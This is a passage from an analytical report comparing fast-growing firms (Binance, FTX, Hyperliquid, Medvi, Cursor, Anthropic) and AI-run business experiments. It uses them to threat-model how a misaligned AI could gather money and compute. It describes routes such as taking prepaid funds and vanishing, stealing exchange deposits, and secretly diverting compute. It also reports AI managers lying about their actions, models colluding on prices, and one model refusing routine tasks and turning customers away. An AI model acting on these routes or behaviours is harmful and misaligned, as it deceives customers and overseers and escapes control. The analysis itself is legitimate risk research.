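Signing up was also quick. For years, a customer could open an account and trade with only an email address, and Binance did not require identification from every new customer until August 2021. Besides saving time, this attracted people who would have refused to identify themselves. They included criminals as well as people who disliked regulation, such as a graduate student who told Bloomberg "The less regulation, the better".

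Binance could move when a regulator objected. It left Japan after the authorities there warned in March 2018 that it was operating without a licence. Malta's prime minister publicly welcomed it that month, though Malta's regulator said two years later that it had never authorised the company. Zhao described the headquarters as wherever the leadership team went. Binance therefore lost some customers when one country issued a warning, but its website stayed open to everyone else.

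Staying outside the banking system limited Binance's business. It could not serve customers who had only dollars, and in 2018 it was planning new exchanges in ten markets to accept local currencies. Those exchanges needed local companies, banks and government permission. Binance's weak legal identity slowed its expansion into ordinary finance much more than it slowed the company in earning its first few hundred million dollars.

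### What Binance still relied on

Zhao was already well known in the industry. Before BijieTech, he had built trading systems for Bloomberg and been chief technology officer of OKCoin, a large Chinese exchange. The white paper also listed 23 investors and advisers, including co-founders of two rival exchanges, Huobi and BTCChina. People who bought BNB could therefore look up who was behind the sale, even though they had no office to visit.

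Binance also needed **market makers**, trading firms that constantly offer to buy and sell. If someone wants to sell $10,000 of a little-known coin, but other customers have offered to buy only $2,000 of it near the current price, the seller must accept a much worse price for the rest. A market maker would buy the rest near the current price, and it earns the small difference between its buying and selling prices. Market makers and customers are each hard to attract to a new exchange without the other. Binance told token buyers that its team's contacts would solve this problem.

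Large traders seem to have joined Binance quickly. FinCEN describes a subsidiary of a well-known US trading firm that opened an account in January 2018, six months after the exchange launched, and later became one of its ten most important market makers. In 2019, customers in Binance's programme for high-volume traders produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue. One US customer accounted for 12% of all trading on Binance in October 2020.

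A misaligned AI could take payment in cryptocurrency as Binance did, but it would find Binance's relationships with trading firms harder to copy. A trading firm has to leave large sums on an exchange, and it loses that money if the owners disappear. The firms that joined Binance were less demanding than the large corporations that vetted Wiz, since they accepted a company without a known address, but they still knew who ran it.

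Binance also had closer ties to the United States than it appeared to. According to FinCEN, it employed more than 100 people there, including several senior executives, and an affiliated trading company owned by Zhao had an account at a US financial institution. Another US financial institution worked with Binance on a digital token worth one dollar, and more than $23 billion of the token was in circulation by November 2022. So although Binance began without a bank account, it had dealings with financial institutions as it grew to its later size.

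### What Binance admitted in 2023

On 21 November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to US criminal charges. The Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* lists three kinds of violation: failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, failing to register as a money transmitting business, and breaking sanctions law. Zhao pleaded guilty to a related charge and resigned as chief executive.

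Binance admitted it had put growth and profit ahead of US law. It announced in 2019 that it would block US customers, but its executives then helped the most valuable ones stay and hide their US connections. It filed no suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the period covered by the plea. It also knew its system would match US customers with people in countries under US sanctions, and it caused $898 million of trades between US users and users in Iran.

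FinCEN's order goes beyond Binance's guilty plea in places, for example in its account of false statements to regulators. Binance neither admitted nor denied those parts of the order.

The US Justice Department said Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from US customers between August 2017 and October 2022, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reported about $1.35 billion in trading fees from those customers. Profit can't exceed revenue from the same business, so the CFTC figure probably covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of income.

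Binance agreed to forfeit $2.51 billion and pay a $1.81 billion fine, a total of $4.32 billion. That was about 2.7 times its profit from US customers, although it also earned a great deal elsewhere. FinCEN announced its own $3.4 billion penalty, but the two amounts can't simply be added, because the Justice Department counted about $1.8 billion of its total towards Binance's settlements with other agencies.

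### Would Binance have grown as fast within the law?

*Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* quotes a 2019 chat in which Zhao wrote that Binance would have been smaller if it had blocked US customers from the first day. Zhao added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Garland said Binance had become the largest exchange partly because of its crimes.

Zhao also told senior managers that the United States represented 20% to 30% of potential revenue. If Binance had lost that share from the start and nothing else had changed, the $200 million quarter would have brought in $140 million to $160 million, still far above the pace of the other companies. The real loss would have been larger, because US trading firms made the exchange more useful to everyone else. Checking identities would have driven away more customers, as Zhao knew. Binance might still have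 grown very fast within the law, though more slowly, but we can't tell from the court record how much of its early growth depended on the violations.

### Six years between conduct and penalty

The dates below come mainly from FinCEN and the Justice Department.

| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Binance opens | 0 |
| October 2017 | Misses deadline for a programme against money laundering | 3 |
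| January 2018 | Misses deadline to register with FinCEN | 6 |
| May 2018 | Tells a US authority it has no operations in that jurisdiction | 10 |
| June 2019 | Announces that it will block US customers | 23 |
| August 2021 | Starts requiring all users to identify themselves | 49 |
| June 2023 | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues | 71 |
| November 2023 | Pleads guilty | 76 |

Binance claimed its $200 million quarter before or soon after it missed the registration deadline. The guilty plea came almost six years later. The SEC alleged that by then Binance and its US affiliate had taken in at least $11.6 billion of revenue.

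At least one US authority contacted Binance within ten months of its launch, and New York's attorney general named it in a public report that September. It was the world's largest exchange, and Zhao had been on the cover of Forbes, so the delay was not mainly a failure to notice the company. Investigators then had to establish what Binance was doing in the United States while its staff gave regulators misleading answers and changed internal records. The Justice Department also complained that Binance was slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings.

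As with Medvi, the penalties would have come too late to deter a misaligned AI that wanted money within a year. Authorities would probably treat the AI differently, though, once they knew what it was. They let Binance keep operating while they investigated, then negotiated a settlement under which it survived, but they would have no reason to let a misaligned AI stay in business.

The authorities would also have different means of stopping an AI. Garland said that "corporations only act through the individuals who run them", and Zhao travelled to Seattle to plead guilty in person although he lived abroad. An AI acting alone could not go to prison, so they would have to target its money, its computers and any people who helped it.

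### Since the settlement

A judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison in April 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The SEC dropped its separate lawsuit in May 2025. In March 2025, Binance received its first money from an institutional investor, $2 billion from the Abu Dhabi firm MGX, according to Sacra's *Binance*. Binance had launched nearly eight years earlier, so it didn't need venture capital for its fastest growth. In December 2025, Abu Dhabi's financial regulator licensed three Binance companies, which gave its main exchange the settled legal home it had long avoided.

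Its legal troubles have continued. In *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*, Bonk (2026) describes US allegations about money sent to Iran. Prosecutors are investigating whether Binance broke sanctions again. Daodu (2026) points out in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* that the company is still under a court-ordered monitor. In October, the Justice Department confirmed that it was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement. At that point it had accused neither the company nor its employees of new wrongdoing, according to FintecDaily, a Chinese site relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

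Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. The response was much faster than in the earlier case. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) quotes a Secret Service official saying that investigators identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes of the hack". By 23 November, the US government had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance said it had replaced everything stolen.

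Enforcement was quick this time because the crime was obvious, the victim cooperated and investigators could follow the cryptocurrency. Even so, more than half of the stolen money was still unrecovered after 25 days. An AI that stole money openly would face a similarly quick response, while one that sold a service without a licence might operate for years before authorities acted, as Binance did.

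### Whether 2017 was unusual

Two later exchanges, FTX and Hyperliquid, help show whether Binance's pattern depended on the conditions of 2017. Both mainly offered derivatives, which let customers bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without owning it.

| | Binance | FTX | Hyperliquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2017 | May 2019 | 2023 |
| Results | $200 million profit in second quarter (claimed) | Revenue of $89 million in 2020 and $1.02 billion in 2021 | Revenue of over $800 million in 2025 |
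| Outside funding | Token sale of $5 million to $15 million | Nearly $2 billion from investors | No venture capital |
| Staff | Over 300 in early 2019 (claimed) | About 300 in 2022 | About 11 |
| Bank accounts | None at first | Essential for dollar deposits | Not needed for trading |

Sam Bankman-Fried, who already ran the crypto trading firm Alameda Research, started FTX with Gary Wang. Leaked accounts show FTX's revenue doubling about every 3.4 months between 2020 and 2021, close to Anthropic's pace in 2024. FTX was based in Hong Kong and then the Bahamas, and its growth shows that an offshore exchange could still expand very fast after regulators had spent two years warning about Binance.

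But FTX relied on banks from early on because it accepted dollars. It had trouble getting its own bank account, and customers sent their money to accounts controlled by Alameda, which spent much of it. In November 2022, three and a half years after FTX launched, customers rushed to withdraw. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the next month, and a US judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* reports that much of FTX's business went to Binance, whose market share rose above 60% after the collapse.

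Hyperliquid is closer to what an AI might attempt. It runs on its own blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Customers connect a digital wallet instead of opening an account with a name and address, and they deposit digital dollars instead of money from a bank. Its founder, Jeff Yan, paid for development with profits from his own trading firm. Its revenue of $800 million, divided among about 11 people, is more than $70 million per person, over 30 times Lovable's revenue per person when Lovable reached $100 million of ARR.

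Hyperliquid uses nearly all of its fees to buy back its own token, so that revenue is not money in the company's account. Its small team also depends on others, including market makers and outside developers whose apps send it customers. Hyperliquid grew more slowly than Binance at first, and most of its revenue came after November 2024, when it gave 31% of its tokens to early users.

So the pattern still held in 2025. Customers were willing to trade billions of dollars a day on an exchange that didn't ask who they were, and a team far smaller than Binance's could run it. However, all three exchanges depended on cryptocurrency booms, and they are the survivors of a crowded field, though FTX later collapsed. Binance warned its token buyers in 2017 that "probably hundreds, if not thousands" of teams were trying to build exchanges.

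Before starting their exchanges, Zhao had built trading systems for years, and Bankman-Fried and Yan had both worked at major trading firms and then run their own. An AI might match their skill, and if it could trade profitably, it could use the profits to pay for an exchange, as Yan did. It would be harder to persuade the first large traders to deposit money with someone they had never dealt with, especially after FTX collapsed.

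## How much of the revenue the companies kept

Binance claimed large profits within months of opening, but most of the fastest-growing companies announced only revenue, usually as an annualised figure. A company whose annualised revenue has just reached $100 million may have received less than $15 million from customers so far, and may have kept almost none of it.

### From ARR to money received

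Suppose a company's ARR grows exponentially from $1 million to $100 million in eight months, which is Lovable's average pace. ARR is a yearly rate, so the company earns only a twelfth of it each month. It is also low for most of the period, reaching just $10 million after four months. Adding up the revenue earned at every moment gives this formula:

revenue = (R1 − R0) × T / ln(R1/R0)

Here R0 and R1 are ARR at the start and end, in millions of dollars, and T is the length of the period in years. The result is (100 − 1) × (8/12) / ln 100, or about $14.3 million. About 70% of it comes in the last two months.

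Lovable grew faster than this at first and more slowly later, so its ARR was above the curve for most of the eight months. Splitting the calculation at month three, when ARR had reportedly reached $17 million, raises the estimate to $21 million.

Lovable does not appear to have published its profit, but other companies' margins give a rough idea of how much the company in the example would keep. At Medvi's net margin of 16.2%, it would keep $2.3 million of its $14.3 million in revenue. At the 5.5% that PYMNTS reports for Hims & Hers, it would keep $0.8 million. Cursor reportedly lost about $1.17 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, the example company would lose $17 million and need investors' money to stay in business.

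The money in its bank account also depends on when customers pay:

| When customers pay | Cash received over the eight months |
|---|---|
| Two months after receiving the service | $4.4 million |
| As they receive the service | $14.3 million |
| A year in advance | $99 million |

In the last case, the company still owes its customers about $85 million of service, so an honest owner could not treat that money as profit. A misaligned AI might take it and disappear. But customers can dispute card payments, and payment processors sometimes hold back part of a new seller's income to cover those disputes.

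In this example, an AI would therefore need much longer than eight months to have $100 million to spend. At a 16.2% margin, it would need about $617 million of sales. If ARR kept growing at the same pace, that would take 14.5 months, and ARR would by then be $4.3 billion. Cursor took about twice as long to get near that ARR. If growth instead stopped at $100 million of ARR, the AI would need nearly seven years in total.

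### Revenue, profit and capital compared

The table combines figures from the earlier sections with new ones. The Binance figures are the least certain, because the revenue is its founder's claim and the profit is an outside estimate.

| Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Outside capital raised | Cash held | Future obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 2025 | About $770 million | Loss of nearly $900 million | Over $3.3 billion by November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
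| Medvi, 2025 | $401 million | Profit of about $65 million | None | Unclear | Lawsuits, one seeking at least $100 million |
| Binance, 2018 | About $300 million in the first half | Profit of $446 million | $5 million to $15 million | Unclear | Penalties of $4.32 billion, agreed in 2023 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Operating loss of $1.3 billion; net loss of $104 billion | $141 billion | About $131 billion in June | About $895 billion |

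The companies rank differently by profit than by revenue. Binance and Medvi made profits while growing fastest, although both benefited from conduct that regulators later challenged. Cursor and Anthropic had more revenue than Medvi in 2025 but lost money.

Cursor's reported revenue for 2025, $770 million, was also well below the $1 billion of annualised revenue it passed in November. It had passed $500 million by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025). Putting these two milestones into the formula gives a little under $600 million for the year. The reported figure is higher, perhaps because Cursor passed the milestones some time before it announced them.

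Investors more than covered Cursor's loss, putting in $900 million in June and another $2.3 billion in November, according to Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*. If the whole loss was cash spending, Cursor still ended the year with about $2.3 billion more cash than it started with. A company can therefore gather cash quickly while losing money on its business.

Medvi had no such help, so its $65 million is the clearest example of a company keeping money its customers paid. That figure may be before income tax, because an American company of Medvi's type usually passes its profit to its owners, who pay the tax themselves. Medvi's margin would be higher if it counted as revenue only what remained after paying doctors and pharmacies, but its profit in dollars would be the same.

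Binance's penalties were almost ten times its estimated profit for 2018 and about 37% of the $11.6 billion that the SEC alleged Binance and its US affiliate had taken in by June 2023. Binance could pay because it had kept earning for five more years. In 2018 its owner was free to spend the profit, even though the conduct that produced it had created a large liability that no court had yet assessed.

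OpenAI's losses were much larger than Cursor's. Fortune (2026) reports costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue.

### Anthropic's balance sheet

Anthropic's accounts give very different answers depending on the measure of profit. These are the figures for the first half of 2026 from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*:

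| Measure | Result | Main difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion | – |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million | Leaves out financing, including changes in the value of convertible notes |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $1.6 billion | Leaves out staff pay in shares and non-cash donations |
| Cash flow from operations | Inflow of $3.9 billion | Counts money when it arrives or leaves |

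Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends Quillbrook, the invented invoice-reading company, $10 million through a note that converts into a million shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $50 million. Quillbrook has to record a $40 million loss because the value of its debt has risen by that amount, although it has paid nobody. When the investor converts the note, Quillbrook issues the shares and the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company.

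Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the company went public in November 2026. That stake was worth about $220 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some of the stake came from other investments, but the increase in value is large enough to explain how the notes could produce such huge losses on paper.

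Even without the $72.4 billion, the net loss would have been about $8.3 billion, far more than the operating loss, so other charges outside the main business must account for the difference. The cash flow figure, about 24 cents per dollar of revenue, is the best guide to what Anthropic took in during the half-year, but it normally excludes spending on equipment.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, again mostly from the notes, and an operating loss of $567 million. The operating loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying extra for computing at short notice.

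At the end of June, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash, close to the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Since 2021 it had spent about $10 billion more than it had received from customers and other sources. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some investors took the small gap as a sign of financial discipline. The gap was small partly because Anthropic had raised $65 billion of the total only a month earlier and had little time to spend it. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line that it would have to repay if it used it.

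Its future obligations were several times larger. The $895.4 billion total covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and the infrastructure that supports it. Earlier totals, such as the $475 billion that Kahn reported, were lower, probably because they counted fewer kinds of commitment and Anthropic was still signing contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives an updated total and says when the costs fall:

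| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic's $900 billion obligation differed from a bank loan because most of the money would buy computing that the company could use or sell to customers. But some contracts require minimum payments even if the computing goes unused. The first year's bill is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep growing to pay for staff and other costs too. Dario Amodei says the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

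Some of the commitments are less binding than others. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can also delay some payments by borrowing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Broadcom can lend it money for chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If the 9% interest compounds yearly, $1 billion borrowed this way grows to $1.54 billion after five years. In the meantime, Anthropic would have more cash but also more debt, so it would be no richer.

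Anthropic (2026) then announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private share sale to technology companies, before fees. Zinner estimates that about $117 billion was left after fees, roughly three times all of Anthropic's revenue since its founding. Google and AMD had promised $12.5 billion of it under earlier agreements. If the June balance had otherwise stayed the same, Anthropic would have had nearly $250 billion, a little over half of what it had committed to spend by the end of 2030.

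### Reinvestment by choice

A company that reports no profit may still be able to make one. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Without that spending, and with the same sales, its operating loss would have been a profit of about $9 billion, or 55% of revenue. An owner could in principle have taken much more cash out of the business than the accounts suggest.

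That profit would probably not have lasted. Customers can switch to a better model within days, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter when rivals caught up. An owner who stopped paying to develop new models might have one or two good quarters before sales fell, but would still owe the minimum payments for computing.

The argument is weaker for the other companies. OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research and development. To break even, it would also have needed to cut about 30% of its $5.73 billion sales and marketing budget. Cursor was still losing money on individual accounts in April 2026, although Sacra reports that its large business accounts covered their direct costs. It could have dropped its individual customers, but their recommendations had brought in many of its business customers.

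A misaligned AI would face the same choice between taking money out and growing faster. Suppose it starts with $10,000 of rented computing, and every dollar it spends on computing brings in $1.20 a month later. If it reinvests everything, it has about $89,000 after a year. If it sets aside half of its profit each month, it ends the year with $31,000 in the business and $21,000 in savings, or $52,000 in total. An AI that could wait and expected its sales to keep growing would therefore save very little at first. But it could lose the money in the business if a supplier closed its account or its developer discovered it.

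Such an AI would also give up less by reinvesting than a human owner who wants a house or a yacht. An AI like those in Karnofsky's scenario would want the money to buy computing. A business that made no profit but gave it secret use of a thousand chips could be worth more to it than one that made $1 million a year and had no chips to spare.

### When revenue understates an owner's means

Revenue understates what a company's owner can do when investors will pay for its future prospects. Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, a year in which its losses exceeded its revenue. Its sale to SpaceX the following August was worth 78 times its 2025 revenue. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, calls the price "implied" because SpaceX paid in shares. The former owners' wealth therefore depended on SpaceX's share price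 until they could sell.

Control can also be worth more than a claim on profits. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but, according to the company's prospectus, no economic rights. This gives them great influence over a company with more than $100 billion in cash, whatever their personal wealth. They still can't spend that cash as they like, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, a separate trust elects the other four, and the company's money has to be spent on its business.

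An AI that secretly influenced such a company would face these limits too, but it might only need to influence small decisions. If it redirected 0.1% of the computing that Anthropic has to pay for in the next year, it would get about $70 million worth, more than Medvi's 2025 profit.

Companies also hold customers' money, which doesn't count as revenue or profit. When FTX collapsed, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, nearly eight times its 2021 revenue. An AI running an exchange could steal deposits in the same way and get far more than it had earned in fees, but customers would notice as soon as they tried to withdraw.

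## What staff, reputation, legal identity and capital contributed

A misaligned AI acting alone would start with no employees, no reputation, no legal identity and almost no money. No company in the table below lacked all four, but for each of the four, at least one company had little of it. The table describes each company at about the time it reached $100 million in annualised revenue, except where it gives another date.

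| Company | Employees | Revenue per employee | Reputation before launch | Legal identity | Capital raised before $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown ($6.6 million in 2026) | Founders known for their work at OpenAI | Registered company | At least $704 million |
| Cursor | Unknown | Unknown | Founders little known, some investors well known | Registered company | At least $165 million |
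| Lovable | 45 | $2.2 million | Earlier version had over 50,000 users | Registered company | About $225 million (only about $25 million until the final weeks) |
| Wiz | Over 400 | $250,000 | Founders had sold a company to Microsoft | Registered company | About $620 million |
| Medvi | 2 | $200 million (2025) | Almost none | Registered company | $20,000 |
| Binance | Unknown (claimed over 300 in early 2019) | Unknown ($1.5 million of profit in 2018) | Founder known in the industry | Several companies, no settled home | $5 million to $15 million |

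Revenue per employee is hard to interpret because there are no reliable counts of contractors for any of the six companies. Medvi's figure is 800 times Wiz's, mostly because Wiz hired the people who built and sold its product, while Medvi paid other firms for most of its labour. Anthropic's figure of $6.6 million, which Fried compares with $7.2 million at Nvidia, is the last twelve months' revenue divided by the most recent annual headcount, so it is too high if Anthropic has hired many people since then.

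### What took the place of a missing input

Medvi had the fewest employees. PYMNTS cites analysts who thought one-person companies would do best in consumer software, and worse in businesses that need physical production or face complex regulation. Medvi faced both difficulties, but Gallagher could pay to use clinicians and pharmacies that other firms had already organised.

Medvi also had the least reputation. Its advertising made up for this by mentioning Wegovy and Ozempic, which people already knew, and by using doctors who did not exist.

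Medvi also started with the least capital, $20,000, and its suppliers reduced the amount it needed. It paid The Offer for each customer that firm brought in, so it did not have to buy that advertising before knowing whether it would work. The Offer says Medvi left $1.06 million of invoices unpaid. If so, The Offer in effect lent Medvi 53 times its starting capital, though with a personal guarantee from Gallagher.

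Binance had the weakest legal identity, and customers' cryptocurrency took the place of a bank account.

Several of these companies made up for one missing input with another. Medvi could manage without staff because it had a legal identity and could sign contracts with outside firms. Binance could operate without a settled legal home because trading firms knew its founder. Hyperliquid, the later crypto exchange, had about 11 staff and no venture capital, but its founder already owned a profitable trading firm. An AI without staff, reputation, legal identity or capital would have to obtain one of them first, and these companies' histories don't show how.

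### Why six successes can't show cause

Five of the six companies had founders, investors or an earlier product that people in their industry already knew. This doesn't show that reputation helped them grow, because failed startups may have had the same advantage just as often. To judge whether an input mattered, a forecaster would need to compare companies that had it with companies that lacked it, including failed companies, which lists of record growth leave out.

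The inputs also arrived together. Wiz's founders had already sold a company, which helped them raise money to hire hundreds of staff. Investors then introduced the founders to customers. Wiz might have grown more slowly if the same founders had started with only $1 million, but we can't check this against any company in the table.

Fast growth also brings in capital, so some of the capital in the table was a result of growth. According to Asplund, investors valued Cursor at $400 million when it had about $19 million of ARR, and at $2.5 billion once its ARR had reached $100 million.

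One success can still show that a company can do without a particular input. Medvi, for example, shows that a company can reach $100 million in annual sales without investors. It does not show that $20,000 is usually enough, since many people have started businesses with that much and sold little.

### Project Vend

Staff are the input that AI could most obviously replace, and several experiments have tested how well it runs a business. In June 2025, Anthropic revealed Project Vend, an experiment with Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see how they behave. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, under which it was the "owner" of a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and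 talk to customers on Slack.

Claudius lost money in this first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The amounts were still small. One internal message listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, with $2,649 earned so far.

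Anthropic thinks the new procedures helped a lot. A second AI that acted as chief executive helped less, because it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

People still did much of the work. Claudius had to ask a person before each purchase, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also prevented two legal mistakes. Claudius and its AI chief executive were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered someone a security job without the authority to do so, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

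When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. A misaligned AI might be less generous, so this weakness is a poor guide to how such an AI would perform.

### Real businesses in 2026

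Andon Labs then moved to businesses open to the public:

| Business | Starting money | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco | $100,000 | $60,000 left after five months | Staff ran the shop floor, and people approved decisions |
| Café in Stockholm | $21,000 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent in about four weeks | Staff made and served the food |
| 15 online businesses | $15,000 in total | $826 in sales and a loss of $2,742 in 77 hours | Officially none, but the AIs sent some tasks to a person |

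Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market, mostly runs on Claude models. It tracks deliveries and deals with suppliers. But Felix Carson, who works there, told IEEE Spectrum (as quoted by Slashdot) that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. An SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon, although the shop is in a good location.

Luna's memory was unreliable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote itself. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also lied about what it had done in the store and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

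The Stockholm café had similar problems. Its AI manager, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs said this happened because earlier orders no longer fit in the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

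Some of the café's early spending went on setup, so the first month probably made the business look worse than it was. But it was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

The newest experiment used more capable models and let them choose their businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of 15 online businesses, five run by each of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, email and a browser. The AIs could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within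 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest loss because it was the least active. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers it could have served in time.

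Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to a working business than its loss suggests. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total, and all its sales came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover the spending if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. All the losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true results were worse.

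These trials lasted just over three days, too short to show whether the businesses would have improved. Medvi won 300 customers in its first month, or about 10 a day. The 15 businesses together won about four customers a day, most of whom placed small one-off orders, such as programmes for funerals.

### Simulated businesses

AI systems have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine, which costs $2 a day, for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refunds. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, ended the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs. An AI would need about 6,700 equally profitable machines to make $100 million a year.

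The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at Opus 5.5's output price, not counting the text the model reads.

When models competed in a version of the test, they began coordinating prices by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price fixing is illegal for real competitors, so some of an AI's simulated earnings could come from conduct that would get a real company into legal trouble.

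Harder simulations give worse results:

- Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had five AI agents each run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a program following fixed rules for restocking.
- Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had 15 models run a shop that imports and resells goods, using real supplier data from Alibaba. The models lost money in 51% of runs. The best model more than doubled its capital, but a strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much as that model's average.
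- *CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a software startup for 500 days. Current models still struggled to plan and adapt over that long.

A simulated vending machine already has customers walking past, so the model running it mainly has to keep it stocked at good prices. The models running Andon Labs' online businesses had to find something people wanted and get them to notice it. This difference may be part of why GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money 31 times in a simulated year with a vending machine, while GPT-6.2 Astra made no real sales in three days with an online business. GPT-6.2 Astra's caution also contributed.

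Ordinary office work is difficult for these models too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Medvi made heavy use of weaker models, but Gallagher was there to correct them.

### Work an AI can do and standing it cannot hold

Better models could do more of a company's work, but they would not gain the legal standing to own the company. Andon Market calls itself "San Francisco’s first AI-owned boutique" on its website, which lists Luna, an AI, as the owner, but Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease. Luna chose the two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026). When Luna recommended dismissing a worker in August, people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For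 First Time At San Francisco Store*).

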